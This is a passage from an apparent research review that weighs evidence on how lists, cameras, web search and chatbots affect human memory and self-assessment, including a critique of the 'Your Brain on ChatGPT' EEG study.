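The leading explanation is that people who expect to have a list don't bother to memorise it, because memorising takes effort and they gain nothing from it if they can copy the answers. Kelly and Risko tested this by recording how long people spent on each word. In the first experiment, people warned that the fourth list would disappear spent about 0.76 seconds longer on each word than they had in the third round. In the repeat, the increase was about 0.53 seconds. The unwarned participants hardly changed their pace. Afterwards, 82% of the warned group reported using some technique to remember the words, such as making up a story that linked them, compared with 40% of the unwarned group. In the repeat, the figures were 55% and 27%.

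These results, like those of the warned picture-copiers, are evidence against the idea that a period of offloading damages memory itself. The warned participants had also relied on their lists for three rounds, yet they could still memorise when they had a reason to.

Less effort does not seem to explain the whole loss. Kelly and Risko used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups operates through a third variable. The change in study time accounted for 21% of the loss in one experiment and 27% in the other, and the use of a technique accounted for 45% and 37%. These measures are crude because everybody had to spend some time typing, which hides how little the unwarned group might have studied otherwise, and because people described their techniques after the test, when a poor result could have influenced their answers. Better measures might raise the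 share that effort explains.

The rest may come from the test itself. Only the unwarned group learns, just before recalling the words, that the list is gone, and Kelly and Risko suggest that surprise or worry could disrupt recall. The standard procedure cannot rule this out, because the group that prepares less is always the group that gets the unpleasant surprise. The Waterloo group has other evidence that effort does not fully explain the difference. In *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025), people who expected to get part of the list back seemed to study about as hard as people who expected nothing, yet they recalled less when they did not get that part back.

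If the effort explanation is right, offloading resembles directed forgetting. In those experiments, people see a series of items, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. When later tested on everything, they recall fewer of the items they were told to forget, probably because they stopped rehearsing them. Saving a word to a list may similarly prompt people to stop rehearsing it. But people usually plan to come back to what they store, whereas they have no further use for something they were told to forget. Offloading therefore gives them a reason to stop rehearsing but no reason to suppress the memory.

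If people who store information mainly stop rehearsing it, they should still remember things that need little rehearsal. Kelly and Risko report that their earlier work showed this pattern. The memory loss was often greater for words at the beginning of a list, which people normally rehearse most, than for words at the end. A word in large red type among smaller white ones was easier to recall than its neighbours, whether or not people expected to have the list. The loss has consistently been greater at the beginning of the list, but the size of this effect has varied a good deal between experiments.

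Researchers disagree about whether people remember the gist of what they store. A shopper who has lost a list might forget the apples and the milk but remember needing fruit and dairy products. Lu and colleagues found that people who relied on a list forgot individual words but remembered the theme, which would help them work out where to look. Directed forgetting, by contrast, impairs memory for both the words and the theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen suspected that Lu and colleagues' result depended on using lists of only 10 to 15 words with a single obvious theme. Their own final list mixed six words from each of eight categories in random order.

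In the Jerusalem experiments, students who had expected to have the list recalled words from fewer categories. This is weak evidence that they remembered less of the gist, because anyone who recalls fewer words will probably recall words from fewer categories. But they were also less likely to recall words of the same category together, on a score that adjusts for the number recalled (d of 1.04 and 1.40). So people can remember less of the gist too, at least when the material is not built around one theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that memory for where things are stored may also be worse. They did not test this, but their result is a further reason to doubt that people exchange memory of a fact for memory of where to find it.

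The kind of test makes a large difference. In free recall, people must produce the words without cues, whereas in a recognition test they see a word and say whether it appeared before. Kelly and colleagues used recognition in five preregistered experiments. In the first two, with 39 and 55 students, recognition of old words was only about two to four percentage points lower when people expected to have their list during the test (d of 0.22 and 0.30). Under the effort explanation, the gap should be smaller for recognition than for recall, because trying to memorise words usually helps recall more.

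Magen and Tomer-Offen, however, found a large cost in recognition as well. Their students recognised 68% of the old words if they had expected to have the list and about 85% if they had not. The results probably differ partly because the Waterloo students never depended much on their lists. Even with the list beside them, they recognised only about 85% of the old words, though checking it could have given them nearly all. In the first experiment, 72% said they had planned to rely mostly or only on their own memory in the round without warning. Magen and Tomer-Offen's students, in Jerusalem, had copied almost every word from their lists in the earlier rounds because they were preparing for recall tests. They also took a recall test just before the recognition test, which gave extra practice to those who remembered more. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much people expected to rely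 on what they had stored.

### When people know a test is coming

If offloading weakens memory because people don't try to learn, warning them about the memory test should reduce the effect. Grinschgl and colleagues tested this in two more picture-copying experiments, both preregistered and each with 172 new students, and found mixed results.

In one experiment, students copied arrangements of eight pictures. Half knew that a memory test would follow, and half of each group had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to look at the original again.

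| | Pictures placed correctly, not warned | Pictures placed correctly, warned |
|---|---|---|
| Could look back at once | 4.20 | 5.17 |
| Had to wait two seconds | 5.24 | 6.28 |

Students warned about the test looked back less often and remembered more. But even among them, those who could look back at once placed about one picture fewer than those who had to wait. The students with immediate access also spent less time copying (33 seconds per arrangement against 37, excluding waits), so they too had given up some memory for speed.

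The other experiment used 12 pictures again. This time, students who could copy freely looked back about equally often whether or not they knew about the test, and the warning made no significant difference to their memory. With only 43 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Only the students who were forced to offload, by having to copy one picture per look, gained much from the warning. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that these students may have used mental resources freed by offloading to learn the pictures. But they seem to have recovered most of their memory simply by studying longer. They took 45 seconds per arrangement with a warning and 35 without one. The extra study used up the time that offloading had saved, since unwarned students who could copy freely took 43 seconds. The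 warned students who were forced to offload also remained a little worse than the free copiers at identifying which pictures had appeared, regardless of position.

### What people gain from the store

Storm and Stone (2015) reported in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* that saving one file can make it easier to learn the next. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, their first experiment had 20 students study two computer files, each a list of ten common nouns, for 20 seconds apiece. Before opening the second file, students saved the first to a folder in half the rounds and just closed it in the others. They remembered more of the second file on an immediate test if they had saved the first. An experiment with 48 other students found the same benefit, but only if students believed the saving was reliable.

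Storm and Stone also found that the benefit of saving disappeared when the first file held too little to interfere with memory for the second. This suggests that saving a list lets people stop keeping it in mind, so the old words interfere less with memory for the new ones.

In *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020) of the University of Trier replicated the benefit of saving in three experiments, including with changed instructions and with movements instead of words. Their results indicated that after saving, people learn new material better and have less interference when they recall it. In the third experiment, people remembered the saved words less well, so saving can weaken memory for the saved material while improving memory for new material.

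The seven screenshot experiments by Fabrizio and colleagues found no consistent benefit for other material, so saving one thing does not always help people remember the next. One guess is that a screenshot interferes less with what comes next than one list of words does with another. The claim that saving one thing helps memory for the next is *supported but limited*.

A more obvious advantage of storing information is that people can look it up. Richmond et al. (2024) note that studies have consistently found better performance when people can offload than when they rely on memory alone. Burnett and Richmond pooled experiments on the subject in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026). They found a greater benefit when experimenters required people to offload than when they let them choose, and when the same people did the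 task both ways than when researchers compared separate groups. A second meta-analysis found that people's scores differed less from one another when they offloaded. This would be expected if a list brings nearly everybody close to a perfect score, and it does not imply that their memories had become more alike.

These meta-analyses are consistent with the withheld-list experiments because they measure a different quantity. They compare people who can consult what they stored with people who have only their memories. In the table from Kelly and Risko, that is roughly the gap between the first and second rows, about 50 percentage points in favour of the list. The memory lost by relying on a list is the gap between the second and third rows, 23 points in the first experiment. Pooling studies of the first gap cannot give an estimate of the second, because people who keep their lists until the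 end are never tested without them.

The same figures allow a rough calculation of when relying on a list is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the list will be missing when it is needed. Someone who relies on it can then expect to produce this proportion of the words:

(1 − p) × 0.97 + p × 0.24

Someone who plans to do without the list scores 0.47. The two strategies do equally well when the chance of the list going missing is p = (0.97 − 0.47) / (0.97 − 0.24), or about 0.68. In the repeat experiment, the break-even point is about 0.76. On these numbers, relying on the list gives better results unless it goes missing more than about two times in three, and very few phones or notebooks are that unreliable.

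The calculation gives a copied word the same value as a remembered one. That is right for a shopping list, but a traveller has to remember vocabulary to use it in conversation. The calculation also leaves out a third option, writing something down and learning it anyway.

### Photographs and memory

Cameras also store information outside the head, and Henkel (2014), *Point-and-shoot memories*, tested their effect on memory in an art museum rather than with word lists in a laboratory. Students photographed some objects and only looked at others. The next day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Pictures, Please*, they recognised the objects they had photographed less accurately than those they had only looked at, and could answer fewer questions about their details. They also remembered less about where in the museum the photographed objects were.

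Other researchers have since found the same impairment. *Snap & Write*, a study of students who photographed lecture slides, reviews replications with smartphone cameras and with both immediate and delayed tests. Some replications compared each person's memory for photographed and unphotographed material, and others compared people who photographed everything with people who photographed nothing.

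It is much less certain that offloading causes the impairment. Henkel found that people's memory for an object was not impaired when they zoomed in on part of it, and that they remembered the parts outside the frame as well as the part inside it. The camera saved a picture whether or not they zoomed in. If people forget because they expect the camera to keep a record, zooming might be expected to protect their memory of whatever the picture left out, but it's hard to see why it should protect their memory of the part in the picture. Henkel suggested that the extra attention involved in zooming eliminates the effect.

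*The cost of saving* sets out a simple alternative to the offloading explanation, that handling a camera divides people's attention. Soares and Storm proposed that taking a photograph makes people stop paying attention for a while, even if they get more time to look afterwards. Fabrizio and colleagues describe this as a general disengagement from the experience. Offloading requires people to believe that the camera will keep the picture, whereas distraction and disengagement could occur with a camera that saved nothing.

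Taking a screenshot requires no aiming or focusing, so it should distract people less than taking a photo. Fabrizio and colleagues still found a pronounced loss of memory, which makes divided attention less convincing as a complete explanation. Offloading and disengagement remain possible explanations.

Photography can also improve memory. In *Photographic Memory*, Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017) let people choose what to photograph in one field study and three laboratory studies. People who could take photographs later recognised more of what they had seen, and less of what they had heard, than people who could not. Taking imaginary photographs had similar effects, although no images were stored. Photography apparently directed attention towards sights and away from sounds.

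Participants with cameras also recognised things they had photographed better than things they had not. That comparison is harder to interpret, because people tend to photograph what interests them and might have remembered those things anyway. Henkel avoided this problem by telling people which objects to photograph, but museum visitors normally choose for themselves. This difference may explain much of the conflict between the two sets of results.

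The finding that people remember objects less well when told to photograph them is *supported but limited*, and the claim that offloading causes this is *preliminary*. Even studies that find the impairment in a realistic setting don't necessarily identify its cause. For example, *Capturing the Experience* found that taking photos and videos reduced recall in museum education and attributed this to offloading, but filming also distracts visitors, which could explain the lower recall.

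### From word lists to daily life

Kelly and Risko describe their procedure as a laboratory version of losing one's phone, and concede that it may not translate perfectly to daily life. In their experiments, 15 seconds passed between the last word and the test, and in Jerusalem it was 30 seconds. The picture-copying sessions lasted about an hour in all, and the museum test came a day later. People usually want their notes after days or months. By then, those who had studied the material would have forgotten much of it too, and the gap between them and the people who relied on notes might shrink. People also reread their notes and calendars, which gives them more chances to learn, but in the withheld-list experiments they see each list only once.

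Daily life also offers more cues than a free-recall test. A shopper who has lost the list still walks past the milk, and recognising it as something to buy is easier than naming it from memory. The small losses that Kelly and colleagues found in recognition may therefore reflect some everyday situations better than the large losses in free recall. For other tasks, such as giving a talk after the slides have failed, people need something closer to free recall.

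Perhaps the most artificial feature is that participants had to store every word, whereas people outside the laboratory choose what to store. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, gave people that choice in four experiments. In the first, 27 participants studied lists of 40 word pairs and could save up to half of each list to a computer. Half the pairs were easy because the words were related, and half were hard. At the test, participants could sometimes give up a few points to ask for the first two letters of the missing word, but the computer could provide this hint only for pairs they had saved.

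Participants mostly saved the hard pairs, and the hints improved their scores. In the later experiments, people were more likely to ask for help when they had little confidence in their memory. This is a sensible strategy, and it limits what people stand to lose, because they might have forgotten many of the saved items anyway. A survey of what people remember from their phones would therefore exaggerate the harm, because the entries in a phone are disproportionately the ones that were already hard to remember.

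## Does searching online make people overrate what they know?

Hu and colleagues' participants saved the hardest items and asked for help only when unsure. This works well if people can judge what they know, but searching the web may distort that judgement. In several laboratories, people rated their knowledge or memory more highly after looking things up than after working without a search engine. There is fairly good evidence that ratings rise when searching is quick and easy. It is less certain whether they end up too high, because many of the experiments never tested what people knew, and researchers still disagree about why ratings rise.

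A higher self-rating can be more accurate. In the last of three studies in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, Flanagin and Lew (2022) found that the most competent participants tended to underestimate their performance, and that web access removed this tendency. Researchers therefore have to check ratings against scores on an unassisted test.

### Explanations and trivia

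*Searching for explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on how well people think they can explain things. Participants first dealt with questions such as how a zipper works, some by searching the web and others without it. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects that nobody had looked up, such as American history. Those who had searched the web rated themselves higher, which Fisher and colleagues call an illusion.

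Several of the nine experiments tested simpler explanations. Searchers still rated themselves higher when the comparison group received the same text without searching for it, so extra reading does not explain the difference. Searching did not raise people's ratings on questions about their own lives, which no search engine could answer, and this counts against a general boost in confidence. Finding the answer was not essential either, because ratings rose even when the researchers had filtered the search to return nothing useful.

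But the researchers did not grade anyone's explanations, as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. The nine experiments are evidence that people who search online rate their own knowledge higher than people who don't, but they can't show whose ratings are more accurate.

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, used trivia, which is easier to mark, in eight experiments with 1,917 people in total. In the basic version, participants answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google, then filled in a questionnaire on "cognitive self-esteem", or confidence in one's own mind. The questionnaire included statements such as "I am smart" and "I have a better memory than most people", as well as statements about knowing where to find answers (Reynolds, 2021,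 *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*). The Google users got more questions right and felt better able to find information. They also rated their own memory more highly, although they had got many of their answers from Google.

In the second experiment, Ward asked people to predict their score on another quiz, which they would take without outside help. Those who had used Google for the first quiz predicted higher scores. In the third experiment, Ward also gave participants the second quiz. The Google users again predicted higher scores but did no better than the others. This is the strongest evidence of overrating in the series because it compares people's predictions with their scores on an unassisted test.

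The remaining experiments varied the search conditions. The table follows the account in Sanchez (2022), *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*.

| What Ward changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some people without Google heard, falsely, that they had got 8 out of 10 right | Those who believed it were as confident in their memory as the Google users |
| Some Google users had to write down their own answer before searching | They were less confident and predicted lower scores than ordinary Google users |
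| Google's results took 25 seconds to appear | People were no more confident than those without Google |
| The questions were easy, medium or hard | Google raised self-ratings and predictions for medium questions, only predictions for hard ones, and neither for easy ones |
| Some people got a link to the relevant Wikipedia page instead of using Google | They were better at remembering which answers had come from the internet |

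The false feedback experiment suggests that doing well on a quiz can by itself raise people's opinion of their memory. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants weren't randomly assigned to believe the feedback. People who know a lot of trivia have more reason to believe they got eight questions right, and they may have been more confident to begin with.

The delay and the written answers are better evidence. In both cases people could still find the correct answers with Google, so pleasure at a high score can't fully explain the higher ratings. Ward's experiments averaged about 240 people each. By the rule given earlier, that gives 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.37 with two equal groups, or 0.45 with three, so the series could detect medium effects but might miss small ones.

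### Repeating the experiments

Other teams have mostly found the same pattern. In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Hamilton and Yao (2018) gave people a ten-item quiz. Those told to use Google reported higher cognitive self-esteem than those told not to and those given no instructions about it. People who searched on their own phone or laptop also rated themselves higher than those who used the laboratory's devices.

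A newer study from a university course is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search*, measured the self-ratings of 164 students with and without access to search tools and found higher ratings with access. The condition without access apparently always came first, so the students could have become more confident for other reasons, such as getting used to the tasks. They also report that students with low initial ratings changed the most. That would happen even if searching had no effect, because some people score low at first partly by chance and then score closer to their usual level the second time.

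However, Bittner and Storm (2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching online changes how people judge their own knowledge. Their conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, has an abstract that gives no sample size or numerical results, so it is hard to know how much weight the null result deserves.

Mattes and Pieschl found that people overestimated their performance slightly more with the internet than without it. They asked 166 people, mostly students and trainees, to write answers to some of the questions Fisher's team had used, such as why Swiss cheese has holes. Each person answered one question with the internet and one without, with up to 15 minutes for each. Before and after writing, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of giving a good answer. Two raters who did not know which answers had been written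 with the internet scored them from 0 to 7.

Mattes and Pieschl measured overestimation by subtracting people's scores from their own ratings of their answers. Without the internet, people overestimated their answers by 0.25 points, both before and after writing them. With the internet, they overestimated by 0.60 points before writing and 0.55 after. The effect size (d) for the difference between the two conditions was 0.19 before writing and 0.16 after, compared with 0.55 in the earlier Pieschl study they were repeating.

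Even this modest result depends on the choice of test. The reported p-values, 0.031 and 0.035, match a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test gives about 0.06 and 0.07, just short of significance. Mattes and Pieschl preregistered an analysis of variance but switched to a t-test because scores varied more in one condition than in the other, and they disclosed the change. For a simple comparison of two conditions in the same people, an analysis of variance gives the same p-values as a two-tailed t-test, so the planned analysis would probably not have been significant either.

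People in the study who had the internet were rating an answer they had written with its help, so an inflated rating shows that they overestimated their work, not their memory. They may also have had a different idea of a good answer from the raters, who gave full marks only for an account of how all the important elements interact. Many people would think a sentence about gas bubbles explains the holes in cheese well enough.

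To test this, Mattes and Pieschl showed participants the scoring scheme and gave them two more questions. Ratings of answers written with the internet now matched the scores closely. But the scheme seems to have lowered ratings about equally with and without the internet, since there was no significant interaction between seeing the scheme and using the internet. So differing standards explain some of the general overestimation, but the experiment did not show that they explain the extra overestimation that comes with searching.

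Online experiments also make it hard to check whether participants follow instructions. Mattes and Pieschl required half of their participants to record their screens. The recordings showed that six people had ignored the instructions about using the internet and seven had searched before giving their first rating. Mattes and Pieschl excluded these people, but they had no recordings for the other half of the participants.

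The claim that people rate their own knowledge more highly after searching online is *supported but limited*. Several laboratories have found this effect, but one did not. Its size has varied widely, and slow searches or easy questions can remove it. Gong and Yang's average for cognitive self-esteem is too imprecise to establish how large the effect is.

### Why the ratings rise

One explanation is that people confuse what they found with what they remembered. Ward's 2013 dissertation, which preceded these experiments, describes how this might happen. People often feel that they know an answer they can't quite recall. If Google supplies the answer before they have finished trying to remember it, they recognise it and conclude that they already knew it, though they might never have recalled it on their own.

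Ward's final experiment tested this confusion directly. Participants answered 50 questions using their own knowledge and either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether each was new, answered from their own knowledge, or answered from the internet. Google users credited themselves with answers from the internet more often than Wikipedia users did. Some participants must have already known answers they looked up, but this should have been about equally common in both groups if participants were randomly assigned to a site.

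Source confusion can't easily explain the results of Fisher and colleagues, though. Someone who has read about zippers online and then overrates their grasp of American history hasn't looked at any web page on that subject, so they aren't mistaking one for a memory. The search must have changed their more general impression of how much they know.

Searching online may make people overrate what they know because it feels easy. Psychologists call this ease "fluency", and people often take it as a sign that they have learned or understood something. Stone and Storm (2021) found that the faster people found trivia answers online, the better they expected to do on a later test of those answers. Eliseev and Marsh showed some people a list of search results with page previews before they read the explanations. These people were as confident as those who had searched themselves. Eliseev and Marsh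 suggest that a preview makes the text feel familiar when people read it.

If ease matters, a difficult search should lower confidence. Across nine experiments in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, Eliseev (2022) found that looking up explanations raised people's confidence, but looking up translations and solving word-search puzzles lowered it when the process felt hard. This suggests that the effect of searching also depends on the kind of search.

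Flanagin and Lew tested the ease account with 178 people and got mixed results. Everyone looked up the answers to 15 trivia questions. One group searched at once, another had to think for six seconds before each search, and the third tried to answer every question before searching for any. The third group rated their thinking ability lower than the other two groups did and predicted lower scores on a future quiz. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their memory, and the six-second pause made no difference to self-ratings or predictions, even though searching at once should have felt easiest. Flanagin and Lew acknowledge that committing to an answer first may have effects other than making the search less smooth. It also shows people which answers came from their own heads.

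A third possibility is that people misread the question. When participants who have just used a search engine are asked how well they can explain something, they may assume they could search again, which would make a high rating reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing people brain scans with different amounts of activity and asking which would resemble their own brain while they were explaining. The searchers chose more active brains. The predictions in Ward's study are more convincing evidence against a misreading, because he told participants that they would have no outside help on the second quiz.

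Another explanation fits many of the trivia results. People who answer ten questions from memory find out how many they can't answer, whereas people who go straight to Google don't. If most people start out overrating their memory, the quiz would correct only the first group. Google users would then overrate themselves even though Google had not raised their confidence. Writing down an answer first or waiting 25 seconds for the results would also give people a chance to notice what they don't know. Asking a further group for predictions before they try any questions would test this explanation, but none of the eight experiments that Sanchez describes included such a group. The explanation doesn't work for the experiments in which the comparison group just read the same text, because those readers had not tested themselves either.

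These accounts are compatible, and each probably explains part of the effect. The specific claim that ratings rise because people mistake the internet's knowledge for their own is *preliminary*.

### Learning less and feeling just as confident

In five experiments, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021, *Information without knowledge*) had people study for a quiz either by searching online for information or by receiving the same information directly. Those who searched did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

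This is better evidence of misjudgement than a rise in ratings alone. Both groups studied the same content and took the same kind of test, so searchers who knew less should have been less confident. Even where they were only as confident as the people who had not searched, they were overrating themselves relative to that group.

It is less clear why they learned less. Fisher and colleagues argue that searching reminds people how easily they can find the information again, so they store less of it. This resembles the withheld-list experiments, in which people made less effort to memorise words they expected to see again. But choosing search terms and judging which results to open also takes attention, which may interrupt people's learning whether or not they expect to search again. Eliseev's dissertation supports the second explanation, at least for translations, where searching impaired people's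 learning when it disrupted their study. The claim that people who search learn less than people who are given the same text, but feel no less confident, is *supported but limited*, since the five experiments came from one team.

In ordinary life, nobody hands people the right paragraph. Someone who wants to know why cloudy nights are warmer can search or go without an answer, and searching will usually teach them more. Fisher told Warren (2019), in *Internet Learning*, that access to information has "tremendous benefits" even though it makes personal mastery harder. Warren adds that a boost in confidence might encourage people to study a subject on their own.

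Attempting an answer before searching can help students learn. In *Answer first or Google first?*, Giebl and colleagues (2021) gave students a programming problem. Some had to attempt it before they could use Google, while others could search straight away. Those who tried first later remembered more of the information they had needed. Storm, one of Giebl's co-authors, and two other colleagues reported in 2022 that attempting an answer can help even when people then use the internet. This is an online version of the familiar finding that an unsuccessful attempt to answer a question can make the correct answer easier to learn. In the experiments by Ward and by Flanagin and Lew, committing to an answer also lowered people's opinion of their own abilities, so trying to answer first may improve both learning and self-assessment.

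The wider consequences are speculative. In Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward suggests that people who feel more knowledgeable after searching may rely on intuition in medical or financial decisions and become more entrenched in their political views. The experiments did not measure any such decisions or views, and they were too short to show whether the extra confidence lasts.

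### A memory partner or a reference book

Many of these papers describe the internet as a transactive memory partner, the role that Wegner's theory gave to a spouse or colleague. Ward's dissertation lists three principles by which partners divide up what they remember: they agree who is responsible for what, they defer to whoever has more expertise, and they take account of who had access to the information. Filing cabinets and encyclopedias fall short as partners because they can't negotiate responsibilities, take in new facts on their own or provide information unprompted. Ward concedes that the internet is also passive, but argues that its enormous scope makes up for this, because new information is probably already there and people know to look for it without being prompted.

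Scope is a weak basis for the distinction. A large encyclopedia also contains far more than its owner could remember, and its owner knows to look there. Akgun and Toker call the partnership with the internet "one-sided" because the person never has to remember anything for the internet. By contrast, the theory in the couples experiment was about two people adjusting what they learned to suit each other.

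Source confusion is even odder evidence that people form a memory partnership with the internet. Transactive memory depends on people knowing who knows what, so if people really do mistake the internet's knowledge for their own, they are failing at something essential to the theory.

The comparison between Google and Wikipedia also fits the idea poorly. Both are online and supplied the answers, but people mistook Google's answers for their own knowledge more often than Wikipedia's. Likewise, a 25-second delay removed the rise in confidence, although the same information was still available through Google. The speed and appearance of the answer seem to matter more than any lasting relationship with the source.

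Similar effects occur without any searching. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher if they heard that experts understood it. In another study, people thought they understood psychiatric disorders better when they believed that society understood them. A group of unknown experts is not a memory partner in Wegner's sense. Lew and Flanagin (2024) ask whether technology is a central cause of the confusion or only makes it easier, given that people have long felt they knew things they couldn't recall.

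*Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026) reports four experiments in which searching for some answers made people more likely to search for others, even on a different topic. The researchers found no sign that people did this because they had become less confident in their own knowledge. They suggest that people come to rely habitually on the internet as a transactive memory partner (an outside store of knowledge). This habit is sometimes cited as further evidence, and it seems real, but it may well not be specific to the internet, since someone who has just looked up one word in a dictionary may also use it for the next.

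A fair test would compare the internet with an equally fast and familiar reference work, to see whether people divide up what they learn with the internet but not with the reference work. People cite the 2011 folder experiments and the studies of self-ratings as evidence that the internet works as a transactive memory partner, and not just as a heavily used reference book, but neither made this comparison. By the grades set out earlier, the claim is therefore *not supported*.

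### Self-assessment with chatbots

Few experiments have tested whether chatbots make people overconfident. *Mind or Machine?* reports two in which using an ordinary search engine inflated people's ratings of themselves, but searching through a conversational agent did not. Chatbots might, however, be expected to increase overconfidence, since they answer quickly and leave people less to piece together. Perhaps people are less likely to mistake an answer for their own memory when it seems to come from someone else. The agent may also have been less familiar, which would fit the ease account equally well.

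Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, compared chatbot-style summaries with web links in seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow vegetables, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who learned from a summary wrote shorter, less original advice, even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts. Other people were less likely to say they would follow that advice. But the participants who read summaries also felt that they had learned less. These results suggest that chatbots may lead to shallower learning, but that people notice at least some of the difference.

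This seems to contradict Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, who found that people learned more when they received the information without having to search, but the two teams measured different things. A quiz tests whether people remember particular facts, and someone who reads the right text without interruption has a good chance of doing so. Advice depends on how people have selected and connected the facts, which they have to do themselves when they work from several web pages. Advice written soon after reading is also a poor measure of what people will remember later.

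In the first study in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used a chatbot to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study, with 452 people, had similar results. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately.

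As in the study by Mattes and Pieschl, these people were judging work they had done with help. They may have trusted the chatbot too much without believing they could have solved the problems alone. The comparison population also came from earlier research, so people were not randomly assigned to use AI. People without a chatbot often overestimate their scores too. Neither Fernandes and colleagues nor Melumad and Yun asked people to predict an unassisted score and then tested them, as Ward did with Google in his third experiment. Until someone does, the claim that chatbots make people overrate their own knowledge is *preliminary*.

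## What did the "Your Brain on ChatGPT" study show?

The best-known evidence that chatbots affect the brain comes from one experiment, led by the MIT Media Lab and reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. By their measure, brain regions were less strongly connected in people using ChatGPT. None of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their first essay after writing it, but 14 could do so after their second. The experiment could not test whether there is an "accumulation of cognitive debt", the paper's subtitle phrase for the idea that saving mental effort now leads to problems later.

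### Three essays, and a fourth for some

The researchers recruited 60 adults, most of them students, from five universities in the Boston area. Of these, 55 attended three sessions and 54 were included in the results. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 18, with some balancing for age and gender. One group could use only ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), another could use any website but no chatbot, and the third could not consult anything. In each session, participants chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and had 20 minutes to write, followed by a short interview.

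The sessions stretched over four months because of participants' schedules. Readers could take the abstract's statement that ChatGPT users underperformed "over four months" to mean four months of steady use, but each person wrote with ChatGPT for at most an hour in the study. The protocol also didn't stop the other groups from using chatbots at home between sessions.

The fourth session was optional and paid an extra $50. Nine people from the ChatGPT group and nine from the no-tool group came. Without warning, the researchers had the ChatGPT group write unaided and the no-tool group write with ChatGPT. Everyone chose from topics they had already written about. The search group had no fourth session.

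### What the headset measured

Electroencephalography (EEG) records tiny changes in voltage at the scalp, produced by the combined activity of many brain cells. The study used a headset with 32 electrodes that took 500 readings a second. Researchers usually divide EEG signals into frequency bands, and this study used delta (below 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). EEG measures the timing of brain activity well but its location poorly, because each electrode picks up activity from a wide area.

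To estimate connectivity, Kosmyna and colleagues used a measure called the dynamic directed transfer function. It starts from a model that predicts the signals at a pair of electrodes from their own recent past:

X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t)

X(t) is the pair of readings at time t, the A terms are weights estimated from the data, and E(t) is the prediction error. With p usually around 5, the model uses about 10 milliseconds of past readings. If one electrode's past readings help to predict the other's, the measure counts this as an influence of the first on the second and calculates its strength in each band. The influence is purely statistical, so two electrodes can seem connected because a third source drives both.

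In the alpha band, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the no-tool group and 42 in the ChatGPT group. The counts were 78 and 31 for delta, and 65 and 29 for theta. A post on Twitter announced a 47% reduction in brain connectivity and, according to *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, a critique of the study, had about 17 million impressions in a day. The 47% probably comes from the alpha counts, since 42 is 47% less than 79. But each count is the number of connections that were stronger in that group, so it doesn't measure how much connectivity anyone had or lost.

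The abstract also says that connectivity fell steadily as people had more outside help. The results for ChatGPT and search engines do not fit this pattern well. Total connectivity was almost the same in the alpha band (0.891 with ChatGPT and 0.901 with search) and higher with ChatGPT in the theta band (0.920 versus 0.826).

People who ask ChatGPT for an essay spend more of their 20 minutes reading and pasting and less of it composing and typing, so their brain activity should differ. Weaker connectivity during a task is not a sign of damage, just as a slower pulse in a lift than on the stairs is not a sign of heart damage. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

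Kosmyna and colleagues interpret low connectivity in more than one way. When connectivity in the ChatGPT group fell from the first session to the third, they suggested that participants' brains had become more efficient at a familiar task. When former ChatGPT users later wrote unaided and showed less connectivity than practised writers, the researchers called it under-engagement. Either explanation could apply to either result.

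The researchers did make recordings that might have revealed a lasting change, taken before the writing began, while participants spent two minutes on mental arithmetic and two minutes at rest. Every group did the same tasks without a tool, so a difference between groups that grew over the sessions would have been hard to attribute to the way people wrote their essays. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* reports that its author could not find these results in the paper.

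### Quoting from one's own essay

In each interview, the researchers asked participants to quote from memory any sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group did so correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 16 |

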